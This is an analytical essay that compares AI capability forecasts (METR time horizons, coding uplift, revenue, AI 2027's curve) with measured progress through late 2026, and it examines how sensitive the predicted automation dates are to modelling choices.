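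If compute growth slows in 2029, the target stays the same and the predicted date moves later. One commenter preferred to keep plotting METR's trend against calendar time, arguing that time predicts progress in semiconductors slightly better than cumulative investment does. Another cited a 2013 study of 62 technologies in which cumulative production did slightly better than time. A third comment argued, sensibly, that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate slowdown should cause a smaller departure from it.

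The new model keeps the upward bend in the horizon trend, but with median settings it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. About two of those years come from AI speeding up research less in the new model before it automates coding. Slower growth in compute and staff, the compute that experiments need, and new estimates of the horizon trend and other inputs each add roughly one year.

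### One number for the bend

The doubling difficulty growth factor controls how the horizon curve bends. It is the ratio of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, needed for one doubling of the horizon to the growth needed for the previous doubling. If the factor is 1, every doubling needs the same growth, but if it is below 1, each needs less than the last, and the horizon grows superexponentially even if effective compute grows at a constant rate. The factor plays the same role as r in the *AI 2027* curve, with compute in place of time.

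If the next doubling needs effective compute to grow m-fold, and g is the growth factor, then n doublings need it to grow by

m^((1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g))

or simply mⁿ when g is 1. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of half an hour, roughly the level at the end of 2025, and the next doubling needs threefold growth. If g is 0.9, the doubling after that needs 2.7-fold growth and the one after that 2.4-fold. The table shows the total growth needed for three different horizons. Kokotajlo thought in December 2025 that an automated coder would need a horizon of three years, and later cut this to one. Lifland's figure was about 125 years.

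| 80% horizon needed | g = 1 | g = 0.95 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of work | 510,000-fold | 24,000-fold | 2,600-fold |
| 3 years of work | 2.9 million-fold | 60,000-fold | 4,200-fold |
| 125 years of work | 1.1 billion-fold | 850,000-fold | 13,000-fold |

For a three-year horizon, lowering g from 1 to 0.9 cuts the required growth in effective compute by a factor of almost 700. If effective compute tripled every 5.5 months, the horizon would reach three years after 75 months with g at 1 and after 42 months with g at 0.9. The gap is wider in the full model, where compute and staff grow more slowly in later years. With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a pure exponential moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034.

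Other people got even later dates. A critic who set the factor to 1 on the model's website got a date of 2042 for an automated coder, and one of the developers got January 2040 with a factor of 0.99. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this setting alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. No existing measurement of time horizons could distinguish 0.99 from 1.

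The authors defend values below 1 mainly by arguing that the horizon must eventually become infinite. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who prefers an exponential has to explain what a horizon means. On the interpretation he finds natural, a lab should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than the model's horizon and use the model for much shorter ones. If the horizon kept growing exponentially, there would always be tasks long enough to need a person. Kokotajlo accepts that the horizon might jump to infinity instead of curving towards it. But since nobody knows when the jump would come, he thinks forecasters should let its probability build up gradually over the years.

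He didn't base his case on the faster growth since 2024. Other benchmarks had also sped up, though nobody expects those to be superexponential, and the rapid scaling of reinforcement learning could explain the entire speedup. In December he thought growth would probably slow down within a year or two. He also found that the current growth rate mattered almost as much as how superexponential the trend was. With a doubling time of about four months, even exponential growth would lead to an automated coder in 2030.

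A reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* questioned whether the infinite-horizon argument should affect the date, since it concerns how METR's measure relates to capability, not how fast capability grows. If METR's measure rose sharply well before AI was good enough to replace a lab's programmers, the lab would see enormous horizons earlier than expected but be no closer to automating its coding. Lifland replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an automated coder.

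That reply works if the forecaster knows what a three-year horizon means in practice. But Kokotajlo says he might change the horizon he requires if the trend were exponential, because he would then interpret horizon lengths differently. This could make the date much less sensitive to the growth factor than the tests suggest. In the example, an exponential reaches a one-month horizon after 46 months, only four months after the g = 0.9 curve reaches three years.

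### The April 2026 revision

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also lowered their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

These cuts follow METR's data closely. METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 had fallen from 5.4 months to 4.3 when it changed its tasks in January. The forecasters also added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Growth had stayed fast, though Kokotajlo had expected it to slow.

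Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, a judgment he made because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement connects either horizon to a lab's willingness to do without its engineers.

The simplified example gives a rough idea of how much each change matters. With g at 0.9, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 11 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by less than two more. With g at 1, the shifts are 20 months and six months. Most of the shift therefore came from the doubling time, which METR's data informed. The forecasters don't list the growth factor among their changes.

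Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention evidence that is harder to convert into months. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the forecasters did, but the forecasters gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

### A forecast without time horizons

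Kwa's research note from February left out time horizons. Its model has eight adjustable numbers, compared with 33 in the *AI Futures Model*, which Kwa considered far too sensitive to the growth factor. Kwa's model gives a median date in 2032 for AI automating 99% of AI research.

The model assumes that AI can do a share f of research tasks, which rises along an S-curve as effective compute E grows:

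f = σ(v(log E − log E₅₀))

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's formula, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. People do the remaining tasks, so research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is 2 times when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times when it can do 99%.

Kwa guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5-fold and 67-fold growth in effective compute, depending on v. With values in the middle of these ranges, reaching 99% would take about two-million-fold growth. At 13-fold a year, the starting growth rate METR gives in the note, this would take a little under six years, which is close to the published date.

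In Kwa's model, capability grows superexponentially only if the inputs do, and AI never automates the last few tasks. Near-complete automation by the early 2030s therefore doesn't require METR's time-horizon trend to bend upward. It does depend on v, for which there is little evidence. In the rough calculation, 99% automation is three years away at one end of Kwa's range for v and more than eight at the other. That spread is still narrower than the one from varying the growth factor. Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible because AI automated so little research before 2025.

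### Coding uplift and revenue

In August, the AI Futures team added two alternatives to time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. They add that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which leads to very different predicted dates.

Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading labs. Kokotajlo had wanted to use it in December but didn't have the data. He also worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and test.

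An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/D)

where D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gives May 2028. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

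| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | February 2028 |

Uplift is less vulnerable than time horizons to the objection about chosen curves. Making each doubling of uplift 10% faster than the last brings the forecast date forward by only three months, because few doublings are left. The same change moves the horizon forecast by 19 months, using the April inputs of a four-month doubling time and a one-year horizon. The choice of finishing threshold is also less of a problem, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

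But the present value is much harder to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study and the 4 from a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thinks its own result is too low. METR (2026) had to ask about speed and value separately in its own survey of AI use. Someone who uses AI to build a chart they would otherwise have skipped has done extra work, but the chart may not be worth the hours it would have taken by hand.

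The survey's fourfold productivity estimate also drew criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that such a large gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. It also disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what Anthropic observed. Redwood Research guesses that an uplift of about fivefold would be enough if it means researchers working five times as fast.

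The evidence for the doubling time is even thinner. It comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff seven months apart. The first gave a median uplift of 1.25 among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second gave a geometric mean of 4 for a different model. Taken at face value, these figures imply that uplift minus one grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

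Two surveys are too few to test the shape of a curve. If uplift minus 1 is assumed to grow exponentially, the curve through both results reaches 20 in September 2026, whereas a straight line through them reaches 20 in September 2029. Subtracting 1 also magnifies small errors in the earlier survey. If the true uplift at that time had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the amount above 1 would have been twice as large, and there would have been one fewer doubling between the surveys.

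The forecasters argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown significantly. This is right if people overstate the gain above 1 by the same proportion each time. But if they overstate total uplift by the same proportion, the gain has grown faster than the surveys suggest. For example, correcting for this by lowering both results by a fifth would turn 1.25 into 1, which means no help from AI, and the doubling time would be undefined because the gain would start at zero.

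The other new anchor was the leading AI developer's revenue, which, according to AI Futures Project, has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The model extends this relationship to the revenue a forecaster thinks a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. At the index's current rate of 15 points a year, revenue would keep growing tenfold annually, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold growth.

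Revenue is easy to measure but depends on much besides capability. A commenter on the AI Futures Project site distrusted this anchor most, because customers' trial projects and financing from suppliers could keep revenue rising. Another pointed out that competition could hold revenue down however capable AI became. When a reader suggested relying on revenue in December, Lifland had objected that startups' growth usually slows as they get bigger, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is a poor default.

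All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what results they would give. But the methods share assumptions about future compute, staff and software progress, and each depends on guesses by the forecasters, who admit they may have chosen values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

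The table shows how the median dates for an automated coder moved. The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The three forecasters used the same model and largely the same evidence, yet in August their medians were up to 26 months apart. They disagreed much more about how late an automated coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Lifland had moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

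### The November 2026 forecast

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. The assessment included estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From these, they calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

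The focus also shifted to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. Now every forecaster thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. The forecasters combined several simple extrapolations with a filtered version of their model.

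| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the levels of automation in Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | 2027 |
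| *AI Futures Model*, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model compares AI's taste with the spread among human researchers. In August, the forecasters' median estimates put the value of a top researcher's taste at 4 to 4.35 times that of a typical researcher's. The straight-line method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent pace. It still gives a date in 2027, so the forecast doesn't rely on accelerating improvement.

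It does rely on knowing how good AI's taste is now, and the evidence on that is mixed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers. In METR's November tests, no AI designed an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful.

The last row of the table comes from running the *AI Futures Model* many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4%. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's in September 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was five months later.

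Filtering is a reasonable way to update a model if the new measurement is reliable, but METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3. If someone trusts the model's 4% probability that the speed-up is at least 1.7, METR's result would have to be 24 times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one just to make the two equally probable. Someone who distrusts the model can accept METR's figure more easily, but then has less reason to trust the date from the surviving runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been so wrong and reached no strong conclusions.

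The forecasters also tried keeping only the runs in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. This gave later dates, because the speed-up grew more slowly in these runs than in most of those selected on the November figure alone.

The new methods still depend on few data points and on the forecasters' choice of curve. Some extend a straight line, and one extends an exponential for labour uplift, which gives a date of mid-2028. The forecasters suspect that the exponential is too cautious but also that staff exaggerate the uplift, so the date could be too late or too early. Most of the methods extend trends by only a year or two, so the curves have less time to diverge than in the old horizon forecasts.

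The six methods in the table are also less independent than they appear, because several use data from Anthropic or METR's assessment of that data. Many of the other people who revised their forecasts that month relied on the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several such revisions after METR's report, along with many sceptics. One of the revisions was by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months.

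An error in METR's estimate would therefore affect many of these forecasts at once. If the true value were at the bottom of METR's range and AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2, the level the forecasters used for May.

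## How the forecasts have compared with events

A forecast of time horizons can be wrong about the level (how long the horizon is on a given date), the slope (how fast it grows) or the curvature (whether growth speeds up). One measurement tests only the level, two can test the slope, and testing the curvature takes at least three, spread over a long enough period. The 50% and 80% horizons also need to be scored separately, because they grew at quite different rates during 2025.

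### AI 2027's published curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known prediction, a curve on which the 80% horizon reaches about four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, with a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes. A commenter in tdo's thread on LessWrong called this strong evidence against the superexponential model and doubted that any AI system would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year.

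No model reached the 80% horizon forecast for 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had by far the longest 50% horizon of the year, but its 80% horizon was only about 27 minutes, slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a little over half an hour. The forecast curve was too high by a factor of seven or eight, or almost three doublings.

The forecast error looks smaller when measured in months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) dates the first 80% horizon of three hours to April 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach four hours in early June, about five months later than on the curve.

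Most of that delay comes from the starting point. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, one doubling too high. It then predicted three doublings, to four hours, in about ten months, or 3.4 months each. Actual horizons took four doublings and a little over 15 months to get there, or 3.8 months each, so the curve's average slope was nearly right. Some of the catch-up in early 2026 may come from changes in measurement, because METR changed its tasks in January and corrected its curve fitting in March, which raised 80% horizons slightly.

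Lifland accepted in the same thread that it was reasonable to judge the team by the curve. He added that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the model's own central superexponential path, which leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

Some sceptics in the thread did worse. One expected growth to level off and models to fall below even the slower exponential before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and the bottom of its confidence interval was above that exponential.

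### The seven-month exponential

METR's original trend did much better than *AI 2027*'s curve in 2025 and then fell far behind in 2026. The table compares the best measured 80% horizons with three extrapolations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in February 2025. The last column uses *AI 2027*'s superexponential assumption, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, but leaves out any speedup from AI helping with research.

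| 80% horizon | Measured | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | 4.5 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 25 min | 26 min | 38 min | 35 min |
| End of 2025 | just over 30 min | 42 min | 1 h 28 min | 1 h 21 min |
| April 2026 | about 3 h | 1 h | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min |

GPT-5's 80% horizon was within a minute of the seven-month doubling trend, and those of the late 2025 models were slightly below it. In December 2025, the 80% horizons alone were good reason to think the old trend was holding. Four months later, the best model's 80% horizon was three times the trend value.

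The seven-month doubling trend in 50% time horizons was already too slow in 2025, when Opus 4.5's horizon was almost twice what the trend implied. Extending the trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes gives 6.6 hours in mid-September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which was new at the time, could do tasks that take people about a work week. If its 50% horizon was 40 hours, it was about a year and a half ahead of the trend, which doesn't reach 40 hours until March 2028.

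A faster exponential also fits well. Rein guessed in September 2025 that the doubling time would hold steady at about four months, which gives 25 hours for the same date when started from the same 59 minutes. *AI 2027*'s superexponential assumption gives 33 hours. Both are within one doubling of 40 hours, and the difference between them is smaller than the uncertainty in recent horizons.

The slopes are also hard to tell apart. On the *AI 2027* curve, the doubling time averages 3.4 months over the year to September 2026. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, which lies between that and Rein's four months. The results from the 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet are therefore strong evidence against a seven-month doubling time, but very weak evidence about curvature. They also count against the r = 0.9 curve that starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which gives a time horizon of nearly 180 hours for September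 2026.

### The authors' own grading

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used the scenario's quantitative predictions to calculate the pace of progress relative to the scenario. If the scenario predicted that something would take six months and it took 12, the pace is 50%. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at roughly 65%. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

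The overall figure depends on how they average the predictions. In February, combining categories of prediction gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered the second method worse, but the choice of method affects the figure about as much as the new data up to July.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out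 in February 2025.

They grade progress on 80% horizons in two ways, using the same measurements. Progress was at 66% of the pace of the published curve, which is the better test of the forecast the public saw. It was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the actual April 2025 model, which is the better test of the model itself. Neither grade is much of a test of the model's superexponential assumption, since by early 2026 an exponential with a four-month doubling time had reached almost the same level.

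The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after Lifland and Kokotajlo allow for slower growth in compute and staff. At 75%, without that allowance, it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. A pace below 100% doesn't contradict the authors' median forecasts, which were later than 2027, the year they had described as the single most likely.

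Real progress rose from 65 to 75% of the scenario's pace in five months, which is weak evidence of curvature. The scenario speeds up over time, so if real progress were steady, the percentage would have dropped. But the percentage reflects revenue and valuations as well as capabilities, and the July figure is preliminary.

AI's contribution to research moved in the same direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it to be behind the *AI 2027* scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. After METR found in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Mowshowitz judged that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments use different measures, and the second covers only one company.

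### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The leading model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra added a few hours in case the faster recent growth continued.

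Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then. Cotra gave less weight to the 12-hour estimate than to the results behind it. The test suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

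If the horizon was 40 hours in mid-September and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be nearly 80 hours at the end of December. In that case, the January median would be too low by 1.7 doublings and the March guess too high by about a third of a doubling. The main error in the January forecast was its assumed doubling time of nearly six months.

Cotra also doubts that a horizon of more than 100 hours can be measured in the usual way. Fixing one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project can usually be split into parts, and a year-long one almost always can. Many long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If AI agents could divide the work and keep good enough records, an agent that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because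 people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

According to Cotra, agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified work, such as writing a C compiler or porting a large game. These tasks have a clearer definition of success than METR's.

### How other forecasters did

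In October, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, though their six-month predictions would have been quite accurate if read as six to 18 months.

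Todd joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts about AI, in August 2025. Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, which would require the horizon to double every six months from GPT-5's 25 minutes. Models reached three hours about eight months early. Todd predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, which would require a doubling every four and a half months.

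In October, Todd considered that forecast on track. It may turn out too low as well, because at the latest doubling time, a three-hour time horizon in April would grow to six hours by early August and about 15 by the end of the year.

Forecasts about mathematics were much further off. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

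Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its pace.

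Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual score was 81%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Todd attributes the early errors mostly to misjudging the slope of the trend. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI then stayed on the faster trend. Todd also admits giving too little weight to further acceleration, but the forecasts would have been too slow even if growth had not accelerated further.

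### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

All these horizon forecasts concern benchmark tasks. In November 2026, Naam used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that little about real work can be inferred from them. At 80% success, the horizons that benchmark scores imply for the companies' models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

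Naam's figures imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Using benchmark scores, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model from any company on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times the OpenAI horizon and 177 times the Google one.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), which tracks how coding agents affect the company's research. OpenAI estimated how long its researchers' assignments would take a person and how often agents finished them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by drawing the type of curve METR uses through the middle of each range.

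| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, even though calculating it meant extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to much shorter ones.

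Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied. The rough estimates support this at 80% success, where the doubling time is about 19 months, but at 50% they give a doubling time of five months, close to METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents became much better at long assignments, but their reliability on short ones seems to have improved little. A forecaster could use the same data to support fast growth or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen.

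OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. If researchers assign harder work as agents improve, success rates understate the improvement. Success rates also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those to write code for running and serving models.

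Researchers value the agents even though their 80% horizons are short. Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. An automated coder would, by definition, be worth more to a lab than all its human software engineers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, although AI is automating some parts of the research with people still involved. This supports Naam's view that good benchmark results haven't yet turned into autonomous research, but the finding concerns the whole research process, not the length of single tasks.

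### Impossible tasks

One objection to Naam's comparison is that some internal assignments may be impossible. A fault may lie in a system the agent can't reach, or the idea a researcher wants to test may not work. METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed, so far fewer of these cases affect its horizon estimates.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the β of 0.6 from METR's original tasks, the measured horizons would change as follows:

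| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon at all | 1.8 |

If 19% of OpenAI's assignments were impossible, that alone could explain nearly all of Naam's 33-fold gap, so 80% is a poor threshold for comparing clean tasks with messy ones. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less, but the gap is still large. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a work week on METR's tasks, about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes estimated from OpenAI's data, and impossible tasks would explain less than a factor of two.

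The human time estimates may explain much of the rest of the gap. METR says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would take, and its own engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired test-takers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a two-hour assignment there might count as 20 hours on METR's scale. A difference that large, together with impossible tasks, would account for almost the whole gap at 50%, but nobody has measured either effect on OpenAI's assignments.

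METR had also warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. A 33-fold gap is therefore consistent with METR's measurements, but it is evidence against using them to forecast what AI can do inside a company.

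A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by about 18 months at METR's latest pace without changing its slope. Naam's claim that the gap is growing is a bigger challenge to the forecasts, because growth on real work would then be slower than any of them assume. The internal data cover only a few months, which is too short a period to say anything about curvature.

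### The benchmark conversion and Anthropic's lead

Another objection is that Naam estimated the benchmark horizons in these ratios from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rather than using METR's own measurements. That conversion could be wrong, especially for models stronger than those METR had measured.

The estimate looks reasonable for OpenAI's models. Multiplying an internal horizon of 12 minutes by 33 gives a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours. If METR's 50% horizon for GPT-6 Astra is 40 hours and its 80% horizon is a fifth of that, the 80% horizon is eight hours, which would make the gap between the benchmark and internal horizons slightly larger.

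The figure of 26.7 hours for the best model seems much less reliable. The best 80% horizon was about three hours in April, so it would have to double every month and a half to reach 26.7 hours by 1 September. At METR's latest pace, the horizon would have been under eight hours by then. The ratios of 133 and 177 probably result more from the conversion than from how badly AI does at real work.

A third objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead that data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do. This could explain why Naam's ratio for the best model is about four times the ratio for OpenAI's own, a difference of two doublings, or a lead of about seven months. Such a lead can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that gap compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with OpenAI's models at work.

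Anthropic hasn't published the kind of success rates that OpenAI has, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress, and wants AI companies to compete to publish such data.
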